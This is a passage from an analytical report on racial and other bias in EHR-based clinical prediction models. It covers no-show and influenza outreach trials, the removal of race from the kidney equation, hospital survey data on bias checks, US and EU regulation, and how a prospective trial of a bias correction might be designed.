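The university also describes a "36% reduction" in no-shows among Black patients who got calls. A fall from 42% to 36% is a relative reduction of 14%, so the 36% is probably the no-show rate itself.

If the rates do cover the complete arms, the trial is good evidence that phone calls can make attendance more equal. It did not test bias mitigation, because the same model had selected the patients in both arms. Black patients whose risk the model had wrongly put below 15% were in neither arm, so the trial can't show how many there were or whether a corrected model would have found them. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, a study of a no-show model at 12 community clinics in Texas, found that the model's accuracy was limited and that some racial and ethnic groups could similarly miss out on outreach, depending on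 the threshold.

More equal attendance doesn't necessarily make health more equal. Flagel cites research in which patients who missed primary care appointments died at up to three times the rate of others, even after adjustment for their illnesses. But the problems that keep patients from the clinic, such as poverty or an unstable home, may also shorten their lives, and a reminder doesn't fix those problems.

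### What other no-show trials measured

*Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight trials, seven of them randomised. In each, a model identified patients or appointments at high risk of a no-show, and the researchers compared some extra action with usual scheduling. A relative risk of 0.61 means that patients missed 39% fewer appointments.

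| Action | Trials | Relative risk of a no-show | Findings by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3 | 0.61 (median) | None |
| Text messages | 1 | 0.91 (median) | No sign of different effects by age, sex, race or co-payment |
| Patient navigator | 1 | 0.55 | Significant for White and African American patients, not for Hispanic or Asian patients |
| Overbooking | 3 | Uncertain | In one trial, African American patients were twice as likely as White patients to take the extra slots |

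Only half of the eight trials reported their participants' race or ethnicity, and only three reported any result by patient group. The three trials of phone calls, the action MetroHealth used, reported no results by group, so they do not show whether calls narrow or widen a racial gap.

The text-message trial is the most informative of the three that reported, because it covered 158,669 appointments. The navigator trial is harder to interpret. A navigator fluent in English and Spanish phoned the 20% of cancer patients with the highest predicted risk, answered their questions and helped with obstacles. No-shows fell from 13.1% to 7.2%. The effect was significant for English speakers but not for speakers of other languages, and for patients with Medicare or commercial insurance but not for those with Medicaid or no insurance.

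Navigators may help only the patients who need them least, or the trial may have had too few patients in the other groups to detect a benefit. It had only 4,425 appointments in all, and some of these groups must have been small. If a group had 100 appointments in each arm and its no-shows fell from 13.1% to 7.2%, the average benefit in the trial, the fall would not be statistically significant (P is about 0.17).

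A fall in no-shows can also overstate what patients gain. One of the phone-call trials suggests that calls reduce no-shows but probably don't increase attendance. Some patients who would have missed their appointments cancel instead, which frees slots for others but doesn't get the patients who cancel to a doctor. Cancellations could likewise close a racial gap in no-shows without narrowing the gap in visits.

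*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia in 2024, which measured both no-shows and completed visits. Over four weeks, 59,994 high-risk patients got either text reminders alone or texts and an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. No-shows were 9.6% with the calls and 11.3% without, and completed visits were higher with the calls, at 77.8% compared with 75.9%.

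Completion rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap. Both arms used the same model, as at MetroHealth. Only English and Spanish speakers could take part, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, so the trial excluded some of the patients whom reminders are least likely to help.

Penn's team had first asked 186 patients why they had missed a visit. The most common answer, from 22%, was that they hadn't known about the appointment. An automated call can fix that, but it does little for someone with no transport. Flagel makes the general point that a risk score predicts who will miss an appointment, but not what would help them attend. Equalising a model's sensitivity makes it equally good at finding the people at risk in each group, but if the groups miss visits for different reasons, the same call will still help one group more than the other.

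### When the action reverses the harm

The action a clinic takes on a prediction can also determine which kind of bias does harm. Suppose a no-show model overestimates the risk that Black patients will miss their appointments. If the clinic uses the model to decide whom to phone, Black patients get more help than they need. If the clinic uses it to decide which slots to double-book, more Black patients will arrive to find that someone else has the same appointment, and will wait longer.

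The two uses therefore call for different fairness metrics. Sensitivity matters most for phone calls, because the patients who lose out are those the model should have flagged but missed. Double-booking disadvantages patients who were flagged but came anyway, so the false-alarm rate matters most there. A correction that equalised sensitivity by flagging more Black patients would improve the outreach but make the double-booking worse.

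Flagel describes an academic health system that faced this choice. Its vendor's model used ethnicity, religion and financial class as inputs. The health system rejected overbooking on equity grounds and tried targeted outreach instead, and no-shows at 12 clinics fell by an average of 9% from the year before. There were no control clinics, so we can't tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway. A study from the United Arab Emirates had the same weakness. It reported a 50.7% fall in no-shows across 135,393 appointments after coordinators began contacting high-risk patients. Four of its eight authors had ties to the vendor.

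Overbooking doesn't always disadvantage the group with more predicted no-shows. In an endoscopy trial in Oikonomidi's review, researchers used likely no-shows to create "fast track" appointments within two weeks, when the usual wait was more than 30 days. African American patients took up these appointments twice as readily as White patients. Patients who took them risked a long wait in the clinic or a postponement, but many may have thought the risk worthwhile to be seen a month earlier.

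None of the eight trials compared patients selected by a model with patients selected another way. Oikonomidi and colleagues point out that nobody has even tested reminders for high-risk patients against reminders for everyone, so the value of the model remains unclear, and the value of a fairer model even more so.

### Geisinger's influenza score

Trials at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, are more relevant to the reviews' finding that nobody had tested a mitigation method in a clinic, because they used a model from a study in Chen's review. Geisinger and the Israeli company Medial EarlySign built the model to predict which unvaccinated patients will catch influenza and then suffer a complication such as pneumonia, a hospital stay or death. In *Prediction of Influenza Complications*, Wolk, Lanyado and colleagues (2022) developed and tested it on the records of 604,389 people.

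They compared its sensitivity in different groups with that of a much simpler rule, which treats everyone over 65 as high-risk.

| Group | Share of patients | Model's sensitivity | Sensitivity of the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92.6% | 43.1% | 16.7% |
| Black | 5.3% | 38.8% | 3.9% |
| Asian | 1.0% | 27.6% | 9.3% |

The gap between White and Black patients is about 4 points with the model and 13 with the age rule. The two methods may not flag the same number of people, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, replacing the crude age rule with a more accurate model seems to have made selection more equal without any fairness constraint.

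Wolk and colleagues then compared White and Black patients of similar ages. The model's sensitivity was 41.6% for White patients and 40.3% for Black patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Age therefore seems to account for most of the original gap. The gap for Asian patients remained, at 40.0% against 26.4%, but it is based on only 87 people.

Matching patients explains a gap in the model's performance but does not remove it. The model still missed more of the Black patients who went on to have complications, whatever their age. The comparison of men and women shows how matching can be too reassuring. The model caught 45.0% of the complications in women and 39.7% of those in men, and the gap disappeared only after the researchers matched patients on age and on the number of visits in the previous five years. Men with few visits have thin records, which are one source of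 bias in such models. Matching on visits removes that source from the comparison, but the model still fails to warn of complications in these men.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers corrected the scores themselves. They used inverse propensity weighting, a way to make unvaccinated people, on whom they trained the model, stand in for the whole population. In its usual form, each unvaccinated person gets the weight

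1 / (1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that someone with the same record would get vaccinated. A person with p = 0.75 counts as four people, because three out of four similar patients are missing from the unvaccinated data. According to the abstract, the researchers used the weights "in the derivation stage to correct for biases". According to the methods section, they used the weights to validate the model and not to calculate risk scores.

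The methods section is more specific, so it is probably right. But even if the weights did enter the scores, they corrected for differences between people who do and don't get vaccinated, not for differences between racial groups. They also barely changed accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.786 without the weights and 0.789 with them.

### What the Geisinger trials varied

Geisinger had already used such a model on patients before Wolk's paper appeared in July 2022. *Informing patients that they are at high risk for serious complications* (Shermohammed, Goren and colleagues, 2021) reports interim results from a trial that began in September 2020. The trial's model had the same developers, training method and number of features (2,371) as the one in Wolk's paper. It may have been a retrained version, because its training data ran to 2019, whereas the data in Wolk's paper end in January 2018.

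The model identified the 10% of patients at highest risk, and researchers randomly assigned 39,717 of them to four arms. One arm got only Geisinger's ordinary vaccination reminders. Patients in the other three also got letters, portal messages or texts telling them they were at high risk. One version gave no reason, another mentioned a review of their medical records, and the third said a computer algorithm had analysed those records.

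Patients who got any of these messages were 5.7% more likely, in relative terms, to be vaccinated within 112 days. The published counts give vaccination rates of 42.6% with a message (12,679 of 29,784 patients) and 40.3% without one (4,001 of about 9,930), a difference of 2.3 percentage points. Mentioning the algorithm made no detectable difference, and only three patients complained.

All four arms used the same risk scores, so the trial tested the messages, not the model or any weighting. The interim report has no results by race. Such results would have been too imprecise to be useful, because white patients made up 95.6% of the sample, leaving about 1,750 others across the four arms. In a group that size, the trial could have measured the messages' effect only to within about 5 points either way, more than twice the average effect.

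White patients also made up a larger share of the trial than of Wolk's data (95.6% against 92.6%). The groups come from different years, and age alone might explain the difference, since the model tends to select older people. A model that misses more of the Black and Asian patients at risk would also tend to produce such a difference.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much a correction could achieve. Of 1,000 White, 1,000 Black and 1,000 Asian patients who would all have complications, the model would flag 431, 388 and 276 respectively, at the sensitivities Wolk and colleagues report. If the messages raise vaccination by 2.3 percentage points in every group, about 10 more White patients, 9 more Black patients and 6 more Asian patients get vaccinated. Eliminating the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients would add about one vaccinated person per 1,000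 Black patients. With an effect this small, making the model fairer hardly changes anyone's care, and a more persuasive message would do more for Black patients than a better correction.

Geisinger also planned to count cases of influenza and its complications. But according to the trial's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2020), there was so little influenza in the winter of 2020–21 that the final results cover only vaccination. It is still unknown whether the messages prevented illness in any group.

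Geisinger registered at least three other trials that used its influenza model. The software company Veeva describes them on its trial-listing website. *High risk influenza vaccine alert* enrolled 80,452 patients, whose clinicians saw either a standard influenza alert or one that marked the patient as high-risk, with or without reasons. *Using explainable AI risk predictions to nudge influenza vaccine uptake* enrolled 45,061 patients from the top 10% of risk, and *Nudging flu vaccination in patients at moderately high risk for flu* enrolled 40,671 from the next 10%. Together with the first trial's interim sample, these trials had more than 200,000 enrolments, though some patients may have taken part more than once. The researchers tested different messages to patients or clinicians and did not test changes to how the model scored patients.

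The reviews' finding therefore needs a small amendment, because at least one model from the literature they covered, or a closely related one, has been in live use on a large scale and in randomised trials. Nobody used those trials to test whether a bias correction worked, although Geisinger clearly had the means to do so.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

In kidney care, a bias correction did change live decisions. Doctors use the level of creatinine in a patient's blood, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail, to estimate how well the kidneys are filtering. For years, the standard equations raised the estimate for Black patients, on the assumption that they have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) explain in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption came from observational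 studies that did not account for other factors such as diet.

A higher estimate of kidney function makes a patient look healthier, which can delay a place on the transplant list. Suppose the equation multiplies a Black patient's result by 1.16 and patients can join the list at 20 or below, which is roughly how the American system worked. A White patient with a result of 18 qualifies, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex gets 20.9 and does not. The Black patient qualifies only when the unadjusted result falls to 17.2. If it falls by 3 points a year, that happens about 11 months after an otherwise identical White patient would qualify.

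In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology removed race from the calculation. This helped patients whose kidneys were still declining, but it did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost under the old equation. In 2023 the US transplant network therefore began requiring hospitals to identify those patients on their lists and credit them with the lost time. Mitigation methods for EHR-based models have no equivalent step, because they change future scores but not past decisions.

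Since waiting time counts towards a patient's place in the queue, the credit moves Black candidates up. This makes treatment more equal by correcting an error in the order of the queue, but the number of kidneys stays the same, so giving one patient an earlier transplant delays another's. To show that a disparity in health had shrunk, researchers would have to compare deaths and years on dialysis between Black and White patients, including those who never reached the list. Patients whose doctors never referred them, or who died before the change, gained nothing from the credit.

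Hoenig and colleagues found that 15% of newly listed patients would not have qualified under the old equation. Because kidney disease usually gets worse, many of them would have qualified months or years later. The 15% therefore includes both patients who joined the list earlier and patients who would otherwise not have joined at all, and the benefit differs greatly between these two groups.

An older reform had a similar aim. Black patients often spent longer on dialysis than White patients before joining the transplant waiting list, so in 2014 the allocation system began counting waiting time from the first regular dialysis if that came before listing. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that the gap in listing rates between Black and White patients then narrowed, but that listing rates fell in every racial and ethnic group.

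This looks like levelling down, but some of the fall may be delay that didn't affect anyone's place in the queue. Patients have less to lose by joining the list late if their time on dialysis counts regardless of when they join. They still can't be offered a kidney until they are on the list, however much time they have accumulated. A before-and-after comparison of listing rates can't separate harmless delay from lost chances of a transplant, and other changes in kidney care during the same period could have affected both the rates and the gap.

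Removing race from a model is not always enough, and replacing it with another input can work better. One example is a calculator that estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean can safely give birth vaginally next time. With race as an input, Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of a recommendation for vaginal birth. The 2021 version replaced race with a history of chronic high blood pressure, which explained the difference in risk. Developers could do this because they had found the cause of the difference and could measure it. The recommendations became more equal, but this does not show that births became safer.

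These reforms are encouraging, but they are limited evidence of how a correction to an EHR-based model would fare. Race entered the kidney equation as a single visible multiplier, so anyone could calculate how removing it would change a particular patient's result. In a model with thousands of features, other inputs can carry much of the same information, and removing race and sex from the Vanderbilt heart-disease model did little to reduce its bias. The kidney equation also feeds into a formal rule about who qualifies, whereas staff can ignore a ward alert even if the model behind it has been corrected.

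### No trial of a correction

No published or registered trial appears to have randomised patients, clinicians or wards between an EHR-based model and a less biased version of the same model. The closest evidence comes from a crisis-line experiment and the kidney reforms. In the experiment, by Adam and colleagues, participants received advice from either a biased or an unbiased model, but the callers were fictitious. The correction in the kidney reforms affected real patients' care, but there were no randomised arms.

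In one case, a mitigation method reached patients as part of an EHR-based model. An NHS trust in England bought a model that predicts missed appointments from an American supplier, which had already removed sex and ethnicity from the inputs because of concerns about bias. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes how the trust adjusted the model using about 18 months of local data. Clerical staff then phoned patients, starting with those at highest risk.

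This is fairness through unawareness in live use, so at least one correction has reached patient care. But the trust bought the model with sex and ethnicity already removed. To learn what removing them had done, it would have had to run the earlier version alongside the new one and compare which patients staff phoned and which of them attended. Without that comparison, a pilot can show whether phoning patients is practical, but not whether the correction made the calls fairer.

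The 2013 warfarin trial showed that researchers can randomise patients between two versions of a formula. For the ward alert, software could randomly assign each patient to the original or the corrected model on admission. Nurses would see the same alert either way and wouldn't need to know which model had produced it.

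## Why hospitals and researchers rarely run these tests

Bias corrections are rarely tested in live care partly because researchers rarely test clinical prediction models of any kind on patients, and nobody can test a correction on a ward where the model itself has never run. The work of assigning patients to one of two models doesn't explain the lack of trials, since it is easy compared with building the models.

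### How many models reach patients

*Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles presenting new models by 2024. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) tracks a random sample of 109 such articles from 1995 to 2020, all of which used regression, a traditional statistical method. By early 2022, researchers had retested the models from 18 of the articles (17%) on new patients or in a later period, and had assessed the effect on care of a model from only one.

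Clinicians used more of these models than researchers tested. Researchers answered a survey about 34 articles, and for 17 of them said clinicians had used the model, at a median of five sites. Researchers had retested only four of those 17 models and had not measured how any of the 17 affected care. Half is probably too high an estimate of how many models clinicians used, because researchers whose models had succeeded may have been more willing to reply. Even if clinicians used none of the others, 16% of the 109 models reached patients, while 1% had a published study of whether they helped.

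*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI in intensive care from 2020 to 2024. Only 25 (2%) ran a model in a clinical setting. Five of those hid the output from staff, five tested whether the model was workable, and 15 measured its effectiveness. Two reviews from 2026 found no studies of a model's impact on patients' care. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 AI studies, and *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* covers 77 models.

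We can use these rates to check whether research on bias reaches clinics unusually rarely. Chen's and Gadhoumi's reviews covered 54 studies between them. If 2% of such studies reached a clinic, we would expect about one, and there would be a 34% chance of finding none (0.98⁵⁴), so finding none is unremarkable. For Liu and colleagues' 267 mitigation studies, that chance would be only about 0.5%. However, 13 of the 25 clinical studies in intensive care analysed videos or images. Among the other studies the rate was about 1%, which raises the chance for Liu's set to 7%. Research on bias may reach clinics less often than other medical AI research, but the difference is small.

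Hospitals also seldom update models already in use, which they would have to do to correct bias in them. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) found 56 models that had reached clinical use. Developers had later updated only 13% of them.

### Research without a ward

The most obvious reason is that many researchers have no access to a ward where they could run a test. Of the intensive-care studies that developed a model, 46% used the MIMIC database, which approved users can analyse from anywhere.

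Access to a hospital makes a clinical test possible, but lack of access cannot be the main reason so few are run. Another 37% of the studies (447) used data from the researchers' own hospitals. Even if all 25 clinical studies came from this group, at least 94% of these teams published no clinical test.

The choice of what to predict may matter as much. A third of the intensive-care studies that did not reach the clinic predicted death, and none of the 25 clinical studies did. Deaths are easy to find in stored records, but staff cannot work out what to do from a prediction of death alone. For example, a hospital would have to decide what a nurse or doctor should do differently because of the score from Allen's reweighted mortality model before anyone could test whether the model made care fairer.

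Many papers also leave out what a hospital would need to try the model. Only 34% of the 109 articles presented the final model in full. These models were about four times as likely to be retested later, though the plausible range is 1.6 to 11 times. But authors who hope for clinical use may be more careful to publish their models, so the omission may not be what prevents testing.

Researchers often blame incentives for the lack of clinical testing. Arshi and colleagues suggest that funders' emphasis on novelty may discourage the evaluation of existing models, and Berkhout and colleagues write that most funding goes to developing new models. This explanation is plausible because a new method can lead to a paper within months using free data, while a clinical test needs approvals, staff and a long wait for results. But neither paper supports it with measurements, such as a count of grants or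 a comparison of the careers of researchers who test models with those of researchers who develop them.

*When impact trials are not feasible* argues that testing a prediction model's impact in a trial is often impractical, and recommends cheaper substitutes such as interviews, surveys based on written cases and before-and-after comparisons. That is too pessimistic for some models, since Penn Medicine's trial of automated calls took only four weeks. The argument is stronger for a ward alert, because a trial that counts deaths needs far more patients and correcting the model for bias may change the alerts for only a few of them.

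### Models that hospitals cannot retrain

The best national data on what US hospitals use come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and found that 69% used predictive models. (One sentence in the paper gives 66%, which is the share that used both predictive and generative AI.)

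It is hard to tell whether use is growing, because the 2024 and 2025 figures were produced differently. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive models built into their health record software. In 2025, 57% did, but it is unlikely that so many hospitals abandoned their models in a year. The 2025 survey asked separately about models inside and outside the record software, and the researchers counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as not using them, whereas the analysis of the 2024 survey left those hospitals out.

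Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2025, 74% had models from their health record vendor, 68% had models from another company and 55% had developed some themselves, with many using more than one source. The ability to build a model depends heavily on resources. After adjustment for size, location and other characteristics, hospitals in a larger health system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed their own. Hospitals with high operating margins were 15 points more likely than the rest.

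A hospital that buys a model usually can't reweight the training data or add a fairness penalty, because it has neither the data nor the code. That rules out most published mitigation methods, including those in 14 of the 15 studies of mitigation in Chen's review. The hospital can still change a threshold or recalibrate a score, as NYC Health + Hospitals did on stored records. But it would probably need the vendor's help to run the original and corrected versions side by side on live patients.

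Buyers may be unable to find out where to look for bias. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, used 11 questions to assess four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. One question is whether the predicted outcome is a good measure of need, and another is whether some data are more often missing for one group. The commercial model, part of the Johns Hopkins ACG system, had the most unresolved questions. No validation study of any of the four models had compared performance between Black and White patients.

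Some hospitals don't know who made their models, so they have nobody to ask for a corrected version. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure of the source rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A real change of that size in a year is implausible, and the format of some questions changed between the two surveys, so the true figure may be well below 16.8%.

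### How many hospitals check for bias

Hospitals check their models for bias more often than the research literature suggests. In Health Affairs, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of hospitals in the 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported, and 44% had checked for bias. The separate analysis by Huang and colleagues counts hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

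| Checked all or most models for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |

By a looser count, 74% of hospitals with predictive models had checked at least a few of them for bias in 2024. Another 21% did not know whether they had, and the remaining 5% or so said they had checked none. Richwine and colleagues report no figures on bias checks for 2025.

These figures need some caution because about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and usually one person, such as the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. The question gave equal false-alarm rates between racial groups as an example of a bias check, but a hospital could answer yes after comparing any metric for any groups. It did not have to say what it found or whether it changed anything, so looking at one chart would count the same as carrying out an audit like the one in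 Toronto.

The survey therefore can't show how many hospitals have corrected a model, let alone tested the correction on patients. It does make hospitals' ignorance of the problem a less likely explanation for the lack of tests.

Checking varied widely between hospitals, as the 2024 survey shows.

| Hospitals with predictive models | Checked all or most for bias |
|---|---|
| Independent | 31% |
| Part of a health system | 62% |
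| Epic record software | 64% |
| Other record software | 45% |
| Government-owned | 43% |
| Non-profit | 55% |
| For-profit | 83% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in a system fits the view that checking takes money and specialists, but the for-profit figure fits it less well. Nearly the same share of for-profit hospitals reported checking for accuracy (83%), checking for bias (83%) and monitoring after launch (81%), so a few large chains may have answered centrally for all their hospitals. Hospitals that use Epic's software rely heavily on its models but check for bias more often than others, which suggests that buying models does not in itself discourage checks. However, the table doesn't adjust for size or wealth, and Epic's customers may check more because they are richer.

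### Race, language and income in the record

A hospital can compare groups only if it knows which patients belong to each. The hospital in Toronto had no reliable data on race or language, and UC Davis dropped a fifth of its patients from an audit because a risk score or a demographic detail was missing.

In 2021 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality asked the public about racial bias in health care algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the replies. Respondents said that organisations define race inconsistently and that the categories fit patients of mixed race badly. One professional organisation wrote that data on patients' social circumstances are "often missing or incomplete". The agency had emailed about 170,000 professionals and organisations and received 42 replies, so these are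 the views of people with a strong interest in the subject and don't show how common the problem is.

Errors in recorded race usually make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose an alert catches 80% of deteriorating White patients and 74% of deteriorating Black patients, a gap of 6 points. Among the deteriorating patients, 20% of those recorded as Black are in fact White, and 5% of those recorded as White are in fact Black. The hospital will measure

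- sensitivity for patients recorded as Black: 0.80 × 74% + 0.20 × 80% = 75.2%
- sensitivity for patients recorded as White: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 74% = 79.7%

The measured gap is 4.5 points, so the alert would pass the standard used by NYC Health + Hospitals, which accepted gaps below 5 points. No one would then have a reason to correct the alert, so poor records can prevent a test of mitigation without anyone deciding against one. The calculation assumes that the alert works equally well whether or not a patient's race is recorded correctly. If it works worse for patients with incorrect records, the error in the measured gap could be larger or smaller.

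Even with better records, developers would still have to decide how to use the information. Some respondents wanted them to remove race from algorithms. Others warned that removing it would make predictions less accurate for minority patients, and one organisation feared that surgeons judged on risk-adjusted results might then avoid treating these patients. A digital health company proposed building every model twice, with and without demographic data, and comparing the results. This would be a useful first step, but like most published research, it can be done entirely on stored records.

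### Staff, money and ownership

Even a hospital with good records has to decide how to carry out a check. In *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2023) report on interviews with 89 people from 10 US health care organisations and their partners, including 13 specialists in AI ethics and bias. The interviews showed no consensus on how to assess an AI product's effect on health inequities.

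The group then wrote its own procedure with help from 77 workshop participants. It has 37 steps for a model already in use and 34 for a new one, and names the people and data needed for each. A project manager and two data scientists at Duke tried it on a model that predicts sepsis in children. The manager called the effort substantial but manageable. Duke helped lead the project and has a team dedicated to such work, so its experience is close to a best case. Kim and colleagues do not report the hours or the cost. Without those figures, the claim that hospitals can't afford these checks remains unproven, though the survey's gap between independent and system hospitals supports it.

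Unclear ownership is another common explanation. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive models said more than one group was accountable for evaluating them, and only 3% said none of the listed groups was. The survey can't show whether sharing accountability means careful oversight or means each group leaves the work to the others. The Duke data scientists ran into unclear ownership when they tried an early draft. They asked for the instructions to say "seek approval from" a named person instead of "engage" that person, because consulting someone does not establish who decides.

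Deciding to run a mitigation trial is harder than deciding to run an audit. Someone has to accept responsibility for using a corrected model that may raise more false alarms on half the patients, and for leaving the other half with a model the hospital believes is biased. A committee that only reviews models before purchase may lack the authority to do either. None of the surveys covered this, so it is unclear how often it stops a trial.

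*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) assigns such decisions to specific leaders and proposes fewer duties for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. This would make the work more manageable, but shared testing might help small hospitals more, because an independent hospital, however well organised, may see too few patients from any one group to measure a gap between groups.

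### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every US hospital. A federal rule of May 2024 applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include both a machine-learning alert and a paper flowchart. The rule has three parts:

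1. A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such a tool.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The second and third parts took effect on 1 May 2025. Most clinical models use age or sex, so the duty to identify them also covers many that do not use race. Optum's score used age and sex but not race, so a hospital that listed only tools that use race would miss it.

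The rule does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap, and it does not require a prospective test. When the government issued the rule, it said that what counts as reasonable would depend partly on a hospital's size and resources and on what the developer had told the hospital. Kim and colleagues had earlier noted that federal and state actions in 2022 and 2023 described the harms to avoid but left hospitals to work out how to avoid them. Their own procedure originally had a section on policy and regulation, but legal specialists on the project warned that it did not cover the subject adequately, and the published version omits it.

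A second federal rule, published in January 2024, covers vendors of certified health record software. From January 2025, they had to give customers details of any predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, how its developers had tried to make it fair, and how it had performed in tests of validity and fairness. A vendor could report poor results and still comply.

In December 2025 the federal office responsible for certification proposed removing these disclosures, often called model cards, as part of a larger cut to its requirements. Runquist, writing in November 2026, says federal requirements are being narrowed and offers sample contract clauses that hospitals can use to demand transparency from vendors. A large health system may be able to insist on such clauses, but a small hospital has less bargaining power, so it would lose more if the disclosures disappeared.

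An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which means unequal effects without any intention to discriminate. Bias in EHR-based models usually takes this form. Optum's score, for example, could underestimate how sick Black patients were without anyone at the company intending it. The order did not repeal Section 1557, but it made federal action over such a score less likely.

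### Separate thresholds for separate groups

One respondent to the government's 2021 request suggested keeping a biased model and setting different thresholds for different groups, as NYC Health + Hospitals tried. Setting separate thresholds by race raises its own legal question, since two patients with the same score can get different care because of their race.

A critic could call separate thresholds by race direct discrimination under Section 1557. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions has made lawyers more cautious about any explicit use of race, although the case did not concern medicine. A hospital could answer that the same score means a higher risk for one group, so separate thresholds treat patients with equal risk equally. That defence is good when calibration differs between groups, as at UC Davis. It is weaker when the hospital moves thresholds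 only to equalise sensitivity, because it may then treat patients with equal risk differently. No US court appears to have decided whether such thresholds are legal in a clinical prediction model.

The doubt applies to some corrections more than others. The largest gaps in New York's readmission model were between patients with different types of insurance, which is not one of the six protected characteristics. A hospital can also lower the threshold for everyone, which avoids using group membership but adds false alarms in every group. Changing the label the model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, also avoids the question, because patients with the same inputs still get the same score.

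Legal uncertainty is one proposed explanation for the lack of trials. The argument is reasonable, but no one has surveyed hospitals on whether they abandoned a bias correction on legal advice.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

EU data protection law generally forbids using data on ethnicity or health unless a specific exception applies, so European developers may not be able to check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups.

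Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets the provider of a high-risk AI system use sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, not share the data with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

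The exception in Article 10(5), as adopted, applies to "providers", who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. It does not mention "deployers", such as a hospital that only uses a purchased alert. The duty to delete the data also complicates later checks, because a hospital will need to know patients' ethnicity again to find out whether a correction still works.

Under the original timetable, the rules for most high-risk systems, including those that sort emergency patients by urgency, were to apply from 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices that need outside certification, which would include many ward alerts, the date was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and extending the exception for bias to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.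 Postponing the rules also affects when developers can rely on the exception, so they should confirm which dates apply before planning a study.

### Do rules encourage testing or deter it?

Supporters of regulation argue that hospitals and vendors will not look for bias unless they are required to. Several respondents to the 2021 request called for regulations, guidance or standards. The survey offers some support for this argument, because the share of hospitals that checked all or most models for bias rose by 12 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, the year the government published both federal rules.

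The timing suggests that the rules may have contributed to the increase in bias checks, but hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September, before either rule's main requirements took effect. Checks for accuracy also rose by 8 points, although the discrimination rule doesn't require them. If a general trend raised both kinds of checks by the same amount, the discrimination rule could account for only about 4 points of the increase in bias checks, and news coverage of biased algorithms could explain those instead.

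The opposing view is that rules penalize hospitals that test for bias. If a hospital measures a gap between patient groups, a regulator or a patient's lawyer can later use the record to prove that it knew, which leaves it with more to explain than a hospital that never checked. The best evidence is Obermeyer's belief that fear of litigation made the company behind the 2019 score less cooperative. However, he was not party to the company's decision, and the company is a vendor, not a hospital.

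The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem because they concern different kinds of rule. A duty to disclose test results gives hospitals a reason to run tests, while liability for known bias gives them a reason to avoid tests that might reveal it. Section 1557 bans discrimination and requires reasonable efforts, but it leaves unclear whether a hospital has met that requirement if it finds a gap, tries a correction and publishes a disappointing result. If regulators said that a properly planned test counts as a reasonable effort even when the correction fails, hospitals would have less reason to avoid running one.

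## How a prospective test of a mitigation method would be designed

To test a bias correction for its ward alert, a hospital would start with two finished models, the original and the corrected version. It would first run both silently on live data. If the correction still worked there, the hospital would randomly assign patients to one model or the other. The silent run is inexpensive and safe, but it shows only which patients each model would flag. A live comparison is needed to find out whether staff act on the new alerts and whether patients benefit.

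### Running both models silently

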